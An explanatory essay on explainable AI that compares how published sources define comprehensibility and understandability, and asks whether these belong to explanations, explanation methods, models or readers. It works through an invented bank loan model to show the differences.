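# Whether Comprehensibility Belongs to an Explanation or to the Method That Makes a Model Understandable

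## Models, explanation methods, explanations and their readers

Explainable AI is a research field that develops ways to help people understand AI systems. Many of the systems that banks, hospitals and public offices use are neural networks, which can perform millions of multiplications to make a single prediction, far too many for anyone to follow by hand. Researchers have therefore built methods that present part of a system's behaviour in a readable form, such as a chart of the most influential inputs or a sentence about what would have changed the outcome. These methods sometimes give conflicting accounts of the same decision, so their users need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones, and one quality they look for is comprehensibility.

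Two evaluators can both call an explanation comprehensible and mean different things. One may have found that readers understood it quickly and without mistakes, and the other that readers knew more afterwards about how the AI system behaves. Published definitions differ in a similar way. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) defines comprehensibility as the ease with which a person understands an explanation, whereas *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines it in terms of a learning algorithm's ability to put what it has learned into understandable form. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues argue in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluation metrics, that loose use of this and related terms, such as interpretability and transparency, makes approaches hard to compare.

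### A loan model and two explanations

An invented bank makes the difficulty concrete. Its AI system decides loan applications from two inputs, yearly income and existing debt. Applicants whose debt is below $10,000 need an income of at least $30,000, and everyone else needs at least $50,000. With income *i* and debt *d*, the system approves an application when *i* ≥ *T*(*d*), where

- *T*(*d*) = $30,000 if *d* < $10,000
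- *T*(*d*) = $50,000 if *d* ≥ $10,000.

Someone with an income of $45,000 and debts of $12,000 applies. The debt puts the threshold at $50,000, and the system refuses the loan.

The bank can explain the refusal in two ways. One procedure looks for a change in income that would have reversed the decision, and reports that "$5,000 more income would have meant approval." Another prints the whole two-part rule. Both explanations are true. The sentence about income is easier to read because it contains one number and no conditions. The rule takes more work because the reader has to remember two thresholds and check which one applies, but it gives more information about the system, since it covers every possible applicant and shows that debt matters. Which explanation should be rated more comprehensible depends on what the evaluator means by the word.

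### The chain from model to understanding

Several steps lie between the bank's system and anything the applicant comes to understand:

model → explanation method → explanation → presentation → reader → understanding of the explanation → understanding of the model

The *model* is the trained AI system whose behaviour someone wants to explain. An *explanation method* is a procedure that takes the model, and often one of its decisions, and produces explanations. The *explanation* is the particular information the method produces, and the *presentation* is the form in which a person sees it. The *reader* is that person, with their own knowledge and purpose.

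The separation of procedure from product owes much to *XAI Handbook*, by Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021). They noticed that some researchers used "explanation" for a simplified copy of a model, others for a set of influential inputs, and others for an assignment of causal responsibility. They proposed keeping "explanation" for the process, calling its output the *explanans*, and using "interpretation" for the meaning that someone assigns to the output. Dembinsky and colleagues adopt this scheme and illustrate it with a neural network that classifies an image. An algorithm called GradCAM is the explanation, and the heatmap it produces, which highlights the influential parts of the image, is the explanans. Everyday usage has the same distinction under different names, with GradCAM as the explanation method and the heatmap as the explanation.

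The distinction between an explanation and the method that produced it is easy to lose in practice, because we can judge a method only by what it produces. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that most evaluation metrics assess the method through its outputs. A score computed on a handful of heatmaps can therefore be mistaken for a finding about GradCAM, the method that produced them.

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) objects that people still treat explanation systems as single blocks, although their content, format and means of delivery can vary independently. The algorithm inside such a system also has parts. LIME, for example, a popular method that imitates a model's behaviour around one decision with a simpler model, combines a readable representation of the inputs, a procedure for sampling data and a procedure for generating the explanation,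 each with its own settings. Changing any of these may alter what the reader gets. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) separates the generation of an explanation from its content, its format and the reader's interaction with it, and remarks that other surveys had analysed method and explanation together.

### Models that people can read and models that need a separate method

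Some models are simple enough to read directly. The bank's model is one, because the two-part rule is the whole model. Linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and small decision trees also belong in this group. To explain other models, someone has to apply a separate method after training, which researchers call *post-hoc*. If the bank had trained a large neural network that made exactly the same decisions, its employees could not find the rule by looking at the network's weights. They could still feed it many combinations of income and debt and record the answers. *Model-agnostic* methods work this way, without access to the inside of the model.

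The boundary is not sharp. According to the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, only the simplest models, if any, can be called "entirely interpretable". A reader can examine any single weight in a regression with hundreds of inputs and still not understand the whole model. Even a readable model needs an explanation method, though it may be as trivial as the bank's method for producing the full rule. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, from the same textbook, describes linear regression as a model with a built-in method, which is reading the weights. Someone must also pick out the part that answers the reader's question, which is why Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, insists that even a transparent model needs its relevant result communicated.

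### What an explanation contains

A *local* explanation, such as the sentence about $5,000, explains one decision, while a *global* explanation, such as the two-part rule, explains the whole model. Each kind comes in several forms, two of which recur throughout research on comprehensibility.

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for its influence on a decision. SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, uses a calculation from game theory. In a simple version, the analyst picks a reference case, swaps in the applicant's values one at a time, and averages the effect of each swap over all possible orders. Suppose approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the reference is someone with an income of $55,000 and debts of $5,000, whom the bank's model approves. If the analyst swaps in the refused applicant's income first, the model still approves, because $45,000 is enough with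 low debt. Swapping in the debt then lowers the output to 0, so debt is assigned the whole −1. If the analyst swaps in the debt first, the model still approves, because $55,000 is enough at any level of debt. Swapping in the income then lowers the output to 0, so income is assigned the −1. The averages are −½ for income and −½ for debt, which together account for the full change from 1 to 0.

These numbers depend on the reference case. If the reference applicant had also owed $12,000, the entire −1 would have gone to income and debt would have scored zero. A bar chart of the results may not show this, so Zhong wants analysts to record the background data alongside the attribution.

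A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea into the debate about automated decisions. Its example is a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. In the general form, a model returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*, and it would have returned *p*′ if those variables had had the values *v*′ and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is small and leads to the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs, but the smallest change is not always the most useful, because some things about a person are harder to alter than others.

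Several counterfactuals can be true at once. The bank's applicant could also have obtained the loan with the same income by reducing the debt from $12,000 to just under $10,000, but the counterfactual about income doesn't show this. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set of counterfactuals for much the same reason, though they do not consider it a defect that counterfactuals leave out the model's workings. They wanted explanations to help people understand a particular decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and argued that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. A short counterfactual can therefore meet these aims and still leave the reader largely ignorant of the model.

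The same holds, to different degrees, for other forms of explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues also list explanations by example, by higher-level concepts, in natural language, and by *surrogate*, a readable model that imitates an unreadable one. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) observe in *Explanation Navigator* that any single explanation gives only a selective view of a model.

### Fidelity

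An explanation can be selective without being false. *Fidelity*, often called "faithfulness" or "correctness", is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) built a music recommender and varied the explanations that came with its songs. They divided fidelity into two properties, using terms borrowed from formal logic. *Soundness* ("nothing but the truth") is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system, and *completeness* ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation covers.

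The experiment by Kulesza and colleagues shows that a designer can vary soundness and completeness separately. The recommender used 100 decision trees to choose songs. They lowered soundness by describing a single tree with a single feature instead of all 100. They lowered completeness by withholding information, such as the overview of the algorithm, and by showing only 5 of the 15 similar listeners the recommendations were based on.

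By this distinction, the bank's two explanations are equally sound but differ in completeness. A third explanation, "approval requires an income of $50,000", would be as short and easy to read as the sentence about the missing $5,000, but unsound, because people with little debt need only $30,000. An explanation can therefore be easy to read and still be wrong in this way, and readers are badly placed to catch the error. Dembinsky and colleagues note that when a heatmap highlights an unexpected part of an image, a viewer cannot tell whether the method has misdescribed a good model or correctly described a bad one.

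### Presentation and reader

The same content can take many forms. The bank could set out its two-part rule as a paragraph, a table with two rows or a small branching diagram without changing the rule. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers took the information in one flowchart of a decision process and presented it as text, in spoken dialogue and in an interactive version.

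The boundary between presentation and content is open to argument. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a widely used catalogue of explanation qualities, puts the size of an explanation under presentation, next to format and organisation. That fits a wordy paragraph that an editor could trim, but it fits the loan case poorly. The sentence about income is shorter than the rule because it leaves things out, so changing the layout would not remove the difference between them.

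Readers differ in what they know and in what they want. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) distinguish familiarity with display conventions, such as what the colours of a heatmap mean, from knowledge of the subject, the data and the model. Purpose matters as much as knowledge. An applicant who hopes to succeed next year may want only a target, while an auditor checking how the bank treats people in debt needs the rule.

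Expertise in a related field does not guarantee that a reader will find an explanation easy to understand. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed explanations of automated credit decisions to legal experts, collecting nine questionnaires and conducting six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and also short of information. The sample is tiny, and the participants were lawyers, not loan applicants. Still, the findings suggest a design problem, since cutting material to make an explanation easier to understand may well worsen the lack of information.

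### Understanding the explanation and understanding the model

The chain ends in two kinds of understanding. *Understanding of the explanation* means grasping what it conveys, and *understanding of the model* means grasping how the model behaves. Zhong defines understanding of the model as how well an observer understands the structures or mechanisms of a model that bear on a question, and understanding of the explanation as how well a recipient understands "the communicated account". Labarta and colleagues describe how a reader moves from understanding the explanation to understanding the model. The reader perceives the display, works out what its elements mean, and then connects them to the model. Given a heatmap for a photograph that a model has classified as a tench (a freshwater fish), the reader notices a red patch, knows that red marks high relevance, and infers what the classification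 was based on.

People can complete the early stages and go wrong at the last one. Xuan and colleagues describe a reader who correctly identifies from a feature attribution which inputs mattered most, then wrongly infers that raising an input with a negative score would improve the outcome. In the loan case, the applicant may make no faulty inference and understand the sentence about $5,000 perfectly, yet never learn that debt affects the decision.

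Two properties correspond to these two kinds of understanding. The *comprehensibility of the explanation* is how quickly, easily and correctly a reader grasps what it conveys. Evaluators can time readers and question them about the content, or use a *proxy measure*, a quantity such as length that a computer can calculate without any readers. The *capacity of the method* is how far its explanations improve readers' understanding of the model. Evaluators often examine that understanding with a *simulation test*, in which people predict the model's output on new or altered inputs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 200 participants, who saw charts with highlighted regions and predicted how a simulated AI would classify the charts. To credit readers' success in such a test to the method, an evaluator also has to know how well similar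 readers would have predicted without the explanations. The evaluator has to look at more than one explanation too, since a method that produces a helpful sentence for one loan applicant may produce a useless one for the next.

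## How the definitions differ on what is comprehensible

Published definitions of "comprehensibility" and "understandability" apply these words to different things. In the bank's case, some definitions would apply to the algorithm that learned the lending rule from past loans, and others to the model that now applies the rule, the method that produces explanations, or the sentence about $5,000 that the applicant reads. Definitions also differ on whether the reader should end up understanding the explanation or the model behind it.

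### Learning algorithms and models

The oldest definition applies to what a program learns, rather than to explanations or explanation methods. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski set out requirements for computer induction, in which a program derives general descriptions from examples. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* quotes his requirement that the results be "symbolic descriptions of given entities", similar in meaning and structure to what a human expert might produce after observing the same things. People should be able to take in each component as a single chunk of information and read it directly in natural language. The bank's two-part rule would meet this standard, but the weights of a neural network would not.

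The 2019 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* derives its definition of comprehensibility from Michalski's but applies it to the learning algorithm rather than its results. It defines comprehensibility as the algorithm's ability to express what it has learned "in a human understandable fashion". An algorithm could have this ability in general and still produce an unreadable set of rules from difficult data. The review blurs this distinction, however, by also calling the notion "model comprehensibility". It adds that the property is hard to quantify, so researchers normally tie it to the model's complexity.

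The same review assigns understandability to the model, describing it as the characteristic of a model "to make a human understand its function" without any need to explain its internal structure or how it processes data. Someone who learned how the bank treats different applicants, but never saw the inside of the system, would have this kind of understanding. A few lines later, the review describes understandability as the degree to which a person can understand a decision made by a model. This is a weaker requirement, as the refused applicant's case shows. The review also calls understandability "two-sided" because it depends on people as well as the model, and concludes that any assessment must take people's skills and goals into account.

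A model can also become more comprehensible through something external to it. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, lists "comprehensibility of models" among the article's keywords and recommends, for complex models, an explanation method that "improves the interpretability of the model". In this usage, a good explanation method makes a neural network easier to understand without changing its weights. An evaluator who attributes the improvement to the model is then describing the method.

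For readable models, it matters less what comprehensibility is a property of. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) calls one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and notes that other authors treat "understandability" as a synonym. The bank's two-part rule is both the model and its full explanation, so by this test a person who applies it correctly has understood both. With a neural network, a person can understand an explanation without understanding the model.

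### Explanation methods and whole systems

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) reviews about 350 articles and tabulates more than thirty notions that other researchers connect with explainability. Unlike the similarly titled 2019 review, it attributes understandability to the method, defining it as a method's capacity "to make a model understandable". The definition doesn't specify who has to understand the model or how well.

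A separate entry in the table, apparently the one for comprehensibility, covers the quality of the language that a method uses. The bank's case shows why the two entries should be separate. Suppose its method gives every refused applicant a flawlessly worded sentence about how much more income they would have needed. Someone who read a hundred of these sentences might still not realise that the bank applies a different threshold to people with little debt.

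Vilone and Longo also found that usage varies between research communities. AI researchers tend to treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, while software engineers seem to prefer "understandability". Vilone and Longo report one proposal to call a system "interpretable" only if users can analyse its algorithms mathematically, and "comprehensible" if it emits symbols from which users can construct their own account of how it reached a conclusion.

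A definition can treat comprehensibility as a property of the method without requiring anyone to understand the model. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detection, the task of locating objects in images, defines understandability as a method's ability to "provide understandable and comprehensible explanations, fostering greater understanding". Comprehensibility, in its table, requires the method to put complex concepts in a form "accessible to various users". Both definitions are partly circular, and it is hard to see how a method could satisfy one and fail the other, except perhaps by serving only a narrow audience. Both mainly require the reader to understand the explanations, so a method that reliably produced clear but uninformative heatmaps could do well on either.

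*In Terms of Explainability*, by Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, applies the words to entire systems. They propose definitions and requirements for self-explainable systems, which have a built-in ability to explain. They adopt the 2019 review's distinctions and generalise them from AI to all software-intensive systems. They define understandability as a system's ability to get people to understand "(parts of) its behaviour and reasoning", and comprehensibility as its ability to "present information in a human-understandable format".

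The 2019 definition of comprehensibility applied to knowledge that an algorithm had learned, while the new one applies to any information. Leue and colleagues use the example of a smart coffee machine connected to a smart home app. If the machine displays "water tank empty", it presents information in an understandable format, even if it has never learned anything. If every message were this clear but the owner still couldn't tell why the machine starts its cleaning routine at six in the morning, it would be comprehensible under the new definition without being very understandable.

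Leue and colleagues also point out that the system that explains may not be the one that needs explaining. In their example, the app would usually explain the coffee machine. The definition of understandability doesn't fit this case well because it refers to a system's own behaviour, whereas here the app has to present the information but the owner wants to understand the machine. This matters because the paper is meant to support formal standards and, eventually, certification. A requirement that "the system shall be understandable" would leave an auditor unsure whether to question people about the app's messages or about the coffee machine.

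### Explanations

The textbook chapter *Properties of Explanations* separates methods from explanations more clearly than most sources do. It follows two lists of properties that Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec drew up in 2018. Comprehensibility is on the list for individual explanations, along with fidelity, stability and six other properties. The list for methods contains expressive power (the kinds of explanation a method can produce), translucency (how much it relies on looking inside the model), portability (the range of models it works with) and algorithmic complexity (the computation it needs).

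The chapter defines comprehensibility with the question "How well do humans understand the explanations?" and calls it "the elephant in the room" because it is extremely important but hard to define and measure. It suggests measuring an explanation's size, for instance by counting rules, or testing how well people can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation. The prediction test requires more than the definition does. A reader who understands the sentence about $5,000 perfectly still has no way to predict the decision on an applicant with an income of $35,000 and no debts. Whether that sentence counts as comprehensible therefore depends on whether the evaluator asks readers what it means or asks them to predict the model's behaviour.

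Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, adopted both lists. They define comprehensibility as the extent to which "the recipient of explanation understands the explanation". They consider this very hard to measure and suggest counting features or rules instead, reasoning that people can usually take in about seven pieces of information at a time. This measure would give the same result for every recipient, even though the definition depends on the particular recipient.

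#### Speed and ease

*A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* defines comprehensibility only as ease of understanding. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, give the clearest definition that also mentions speed. They consolidated earlier lists of criteria for a survey of experts and crowd workers, and described a comprehensible explanation as "easy to understand (e.g., intuitive, taking less time to understand)". They note that comprehensibility depends on the reader, and recommend measuring it through people's own ratings or behaviour, such as how correctly and quickly they understand the explanation.

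Liao and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from *compactness* and *completeness*. A compact explanation gives only necessary information and does not overwhelm the reader. Such an explanation is often comprehensible, but not always. The attribution scores for the refused applicant, −½ for income and −½ for debt, are more compact than the two-part rule, yet many applicants would probably find them harder to understand. Leaving out debt makes the sentence about $5,000 less complete but no less comprehensible.

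Some definitions concern the speed of something other than reading the explanation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, defines *time efficiency* as how long a user takes to build "a viable mental model", a working idea of whatever the explanation is about. It pairs this with *effectiveness*, or how accurately the mental model matches what is being explained. Vilone and Longo use *efficiency* to mean that a method helps users make decisions faster.

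An evaluator would stop timing at different moments under these definitions. The applicant might understand the sentence after five seconds and decide after a minute to apply again next year, without ever forming a viable mental model of how the bank decides. The two-part rule might take thirty seconds to read, but the applicant would then know the whole model. The sentence is faster by the definition of Liao and colleagues, but the rule is faster if the aim is an accurate mental model of the bank's system, because the sentence never provides one.

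#### Definitions that began with models

Some definitions of a comprehensible explanation reuse requirements first set for something else, such as Michalski's old requirement for the results of machine learning. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) applies that requirement to the text of explanations that AI models give when they classify images. It calls an explanation highly comprehensible if it is "easy to read, simple, and accessible to end-users". Like Michalski, it also asks for descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those of human experts, and it cites the 2019 review for the criterion. The five grades run from "Highly complex" to "No complexity", and a separate grade for conciseness penalises filler and repetition.

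The two parts of the criterion can conflict. An X-ray description that closely resembled a radiologist's would be full of terms that patients do not know. A grader would have to decide whether to reward it for resembling an expert's or penalise it for being hard for the end user to understand.

*Interpretability is not Explainability* (2023), a paper on recommender systems in education, makes a similar transfer with the word "understandability". It starts from the 2019 definition, in which a model makes its function understood, and then defines the understandability of an explanation as the user's capacity "to reproduce the system's behavior as described by the explanation itself". The last six words make this requirement considerably narrower than a simulation test, because the user only has to reproduce the behaviour that the explanation describes. The sentence about $5,000 describes the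 model's behaviour for one applicant at two levels of income, so a reader who can repeat that meets the requirement.

The paper then makes understandability, *U*, a function of two quantities, the complexity of the explanation, *ω*, and the complexity that the user can tolerate, *ω*ᵦ. The function has to meet these conditions:

- *U* = 1 when the explanation has no complexity.
- *U* ≈ 0.9 when the complexity is exactly what the user can tolerate (*ω* = *ω*ᵦ).
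- *U* approaches 0 as the complexity grows without limit.
- The curve is S-shaped, so that *U* changes little among very simple explanations and little among very complex ones.

A function of this kind, chosen purely for illustration, is

*U* = 1 / (1 + (*ω*/*ω*ᵦ)⁴ / 9).

An explanation at the limit of the user's tolerance scores 0.9, one with twice the tolerable complexity scores 0.36, and one with three times scores 0.1. Because of the tolerance term, the same explanation can score differently for a loan officer and an applicant, whereas a plain count of rules would be the same for both. But neither quantity measures anything about the model. An explanation could approach the maximum score by being so simple that it described almost no behaviour, so a high *U* would not show that anyone could reproduce what the system does.

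#### Acting on an explanation and understanding the model

Other definitions require readers to do more than understand an explanation. *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera's (2025) survey on explaining large language models, defines comprehensibility as how far users can make sense of an explanation and "act effectively" on it. This depends on factors such as clear language, coherent structure, the presentation format and the mental effort required. Liao and colleagues treat the ability to act as a separate criterion, *actionability*. For example, an applicant told "you would have been approved if you were ten years older" would easily understand the explanation but could not act on it. The explanation would therefore score high on comprehensibility under Liao and colleagues' definition and much lower under Herrera's.

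Labarta and colleagues go further and include understanding of the model. In CUE, their account of how people understand explanations, understandability is "an inherent property of the explanation" with three parts. *Legibility* is how clearly a reader can perceive the explanation's components. High-contrast colours, for instance, make a heatmap more legible. *Readability* is how easily the reader can process the content. They give a decision tree with at most five layers as a readable example and one with more than twenty nested branches as an unreadable example. *Interpretability* is how well the explanation supports reasoning about why the model produced its output. All three contribute to the explanation's capacity to help the reader form "a coherent mental model of the machine learning system's behavior".

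Legibility and readability together come close to comprehensibility of the explanation. Interpretability also concerns the model, though it is unclear how much of the model the reader has to understand. Labarta and colleagues' example of good interpretability is nearly identical to the bank's sentence. In it, a loan was refused because income was $5,000 below the threshold, and an income of $50,000 would be enough for approval. This helps the reader see why one application failed, but it is doubtful that it produces a coherent mental model of the system if the threshold also depends on debt, as it does at the bank.

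When Labarta and colleagues call understandability "inherent" to an explanation, they seem to mean that designers can observe and change the relevant qualities, such as contrast and structure, in the explanation itself, whereas understanding takes place in the reader's mind. They can hardly mean that an explanation is equally understandable to everyone, because they say that the display and the reader's goals and knowledge all influence understandability.

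### "Explanation" as a process and as a product

Agreeing that comprehensibility belongs to the explanation would not settle what is comprehensible, because "explanation" has more than one meaning. Dembinsky and colleagues use "explanation" for the procedure and "explanans" for its output. They compare the procedure to a mathematical function. If *E* is the function and *x* is one of the model's decisions, then *E*(*x*) is the chart or sentence that the reader sees.

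How easily a reader grasps the sentence about $5,000 is a property of *E*(*x*), while how much the method improves people's understanding of the model is a property of *E*. "The comprehensibility of the explanation" ordinarily refers to *E*(*x*), but as Dembinsky and colleagues use the terms, it would refer to *E*.

One of Dembinsky and colleagues' quality criteria, parsimony, is that "The explanation should keep the explanans concise". Here the explanation is the procedure, and it is responsible for making its output, the explanans, concise. But they also describe one group of criteria as concerned with "how the explanation is perceived and understood by humans", although by their own definitions people perceive the explanans.

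Islam and colleagues keep both meanings and add a third. Following the work of Tim Miller and Tania Lombrozo on how people explain things, they describe explanation as a cognitive process, in which someone identifies an event's causes and selects some of them. They also use the word for the product of that process, and for a social process in which one person passes knowledge to another. An applicant who complains that the bank's explanation was hard to understand could therefore mean that the calculation was obscure, that the letter was badly written, or that the conversation with the loan officer was confusing, and the bank would need a different remedy for each problem.

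Leue and colleagues define an explanation as a product, namely a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of a matter, in a given context and with a given goal. They compared four earlier definitions and found that under three of them, something counts as an explanation only if it succeeds. One requires it to make any representative of the target group understand the matter, and the other two require it to make the matter interpretable or understandable to the group. Under such definitions, a letter that baffles its readers is not an explanation at all, and evaluators could not sensibly grade explanations by how well people understand the matter. Leue and colleagues took the phrase "contributes to" from the fourth definition, and it allows for explanations that help a lot or only a little.

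### How the two words change places

The sources use both "comprehensibility" and "understandability" inconsistently, sometimes for a property of the explanation and sometimes for a property of the method. Vilone and Longo treat "understandability" as a capacity of the method, while Labarta and colleagues treat it as a property of the explanation. *Properties of Explanations* applies "comprehensibility" to the explanation, while the survey by Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad applies it to the method. Liao and colleagues treat "understandability", "clarity" and "explicitness" as other names for the comprehensibility of an explanation, but Vilone and Longo's table lists "explicitness" separately as a method's capacity to provide "immediate and understandable explanations".

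The same confusion appears in questionnaires. For example, Sivaprasad (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, used the label "Understandability" for an item that asked participants whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient. The label suggests a question about the explanation, but the item is about the model. Anyone comparing published scores therefore has to check which test produced each one. The table below pairs each of the main definitions with a test that fits its wording, which is not always the test its authors suggest.

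| Source | Word used | What has the property | Test that fits the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* | Comprehensibility | Learning algorithm | Ask people to read what the algorithm has learned |
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* | Understandability | Model | Ask people how the model behaves, without showing them its internal structure |
| *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* | Comprehensibility | Model | Count mistakes when people apply the model to new cases |
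| Vilone and Longo | Understandability | Explanation method | Compare understanding of the model with and without the method's explanations |
| Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad | Comprehensibility | Explanation method | Check whether different kinds of users can follow the method's explanations |
| Leue and colleagues | Comprehensibility | System | Check whether people understand the information the system presents |
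| Leue and colleagues | Understandability | System | Ask people about the system's behaviour and reasoning |
| *Properties of Explanations* | Comprehensibility | Explanation | Question readers about what the explanation says |
| Liao and colleagues | Comprehensibility | Explanation | Time readers and check whether they have understood the explanation correctly |
| *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* | Comprehensibility | Explanation | Grade the complexity of the text and its similarity to an expert's description |
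| *Interpretability is not Explainability* | Understandability | Explanation | Ask readers to reproduce the behaviour that the explanation describes |
| Herrera | Comprehensibility | Explanation | Check whether readers understand the explanation and can act on it |
| Labarta and colleagues | Understandability | Explanation | Test whether readers can perceive and process the explanation, then ask them about the model |

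## Arguments for assigning comprehensibility to the explanation, the method or the reader

A bank that wants to publish a comprehensibility score for its loan explanation letters could rate each letter, the procedure that generates the letters, or how well particular applicants understand them. There are good reasons for each choice, and the choices can lead to different scores.

### The case for the explanation

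One method can produce both easy and hard explanations. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of drawing a decision tree. The drawing explains the model if the tree is shallow and its inputs mean something to the reader, but many readers cannot follow the drawing of a deep tree. A single comprehensibility score for the method would be too low for the shallow tree and too high for the deep one. The bank would have this problem if it replaced its two-part rule with a forty-part rule and still printed it in full.

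Readers also see only the explanation. The refused applicant gets a letter but never sees the procedure that produced it, and an editor can often reword a confusing letter without changing the procedure. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2021) includes this kind of repair in its definition of interpretation, which it describes as something people do to an explanation to make it more understandable. When interpretation succeeds, the result is another explanation that is easier to understand, so it is natural to treat comprehensibility as a property of explanations.

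The fact that an explanation can be clear but worthless is only a reason to check its fidelity as well. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) mention a feature attribution that gives every input a score of zero, which anyone can understand but is completely wrong. At the other extreme they place the literal trace of a model's computation, which is in a sense the most correct explanation and arguably the least understandable. Herrera treats comprehensibility as a complement to faithfulness, since a faithful but baffling explanation may also fail its users, especially when they have little time.

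People ask for explanations because they want to know something about the model, so the complaint that they weren't asking for clarity is harder to answer.

### The case for the method

*Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* endorses researcher M. Honegger's view that interpretability is the goal and explanations are "the tools to reach interpretability". In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez doubts that anyone will find a satisfactory definition of "explanation" for machine learning, and proposes that researchers concentrate on whether their methods help people understand the system. For Páez, people show that they understand a system by using it successfully, for example by working out what would have happened under other conditions, or by repairing, improving or gaming the system. By this standard, a clear letter fails if it leaves the applicant unaware of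 the role of debt, and it seems fair to count that failure against the procedure that wrote it.

Buyers and auditors have a more practical reason to care about methods, because they have to judge a method before most of its explanations exist. The bank buys its software once, and the software may then write thousands of letters, so an auditor who approves it is approving letters that nobody has read yet. The auditor can use the clarity of twenty sample letters only as evidence about the rest.

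But a method cannot make a model understandable on its own. Printing the whole model works well for the bank partly because the bank's model is short. "This method makes models understandable" is about as informative as "this drug works" unless we know which models the method was tried on and who read the results.

Changing the method can also improve the explanations without helping anyone understand the whole model. For deep trees, Sokol and Flach suggest that an algorithm search the tree for a similar case with a different outcome and report the difference. The report is much easier to read than a drawing of the full tree, but it describes only a small part of the tree.

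### The case for the reader

Sokol and Flach define explainability in terms of the reader. For them, it is a process in which someone uses background knowledge to reason about transparent information from a model, and so comes to understand it. A linear regression is transparent, but a reader who doesn't know that inputs have to be on a common scale will draw the wrong conclusions from its weights. Sokol and Flach also cite a study by Bell and colleagues, in which drawings of decision trees misled people without technical training into thinking that the input at the top of the tree was the most important. If the bank drew its rule as a diagram with debt at the top, some applicants could make the same mistake.

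Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, hold that an explanation consists of evidence from the model and the meaning a person gives that evidence. They quote Mueller and colleagues, who say that "the property of being an explanation is not a property of the text" but an interaction between what someone offers, what the learner knows and believes, the situation, and the learner's goals. On this view, the sentence about $5,000 would not be an explanation until someone read it.

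Readers can have difficulty before a method produces an explanation. Before anyone builds a model, *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) assesses whether people understand the model's inputs. A loan applicant who isn't sure whether "existing debt" includes a mortgage will struggle with any explanation that mentions debt, whichever method the bank uses.

Comprehensibility is a relation between an explanation and a reader, not a property of readers alone. The same applicant will find the sentence about $5,000 easier to understand than a forty-part rule, and a loan officer will find either of them easier than the applicant does. An explanation can still be improved for a given reader. The capacity of a method also depends on readers, so the reader is not an alternative to the explanation or the method. Evaluators need to specify the reader whether they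 want to score an explanation or a method.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Evaluators also need to say what counts as understanding a model. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose describing it by what a person can do. They draw on philosophy, psychology, education and other fields to distinguish six groups of abilities. Their running example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the abilities apply equally well to the bank.

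| Ability | What the person can do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Grasp what a piece of information refers to | See that the letter reports a shortfall in income |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output or another aspect of the system is adequate | Notice that a refusal looks unreasonable |
| Predicting | Anticipate the output for a given input | Say whether someone with $35,000 and little debt would get a loan |
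| Intervening | Change the input or the system to reach a goal | Earn $5,000 more and apply again |
| Explaining | Describe the causes of an output or the workings of the system | Tell a colleague why a debt of $12,000 mattered |
| Designing | Specify a whole system that meets certain requirements | Write a lending rule that is accurate and fair |

The ability to recognise, applied to a letter, is close to the comprehensibility of the explanation, while the other abilities mostly concern the model. The abilities a person needs depend on what they want. In the hiring example, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess her own rejection. An auditor needs to assess the system's behaviour as a whole and predict whether it will stay fair.

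Speith and colleagues arrange the abilities in a pyramid, with the more demanding ones higher up, but they allow that someone may have a higher ability without a lower one. For example, the sentence about $5,000 enables the loan applicant to intervene, which ranks above predicting, yet the applicant still can't predict what happens to people with little debt. A method's capacity can therefore be high for one ability and low for another.

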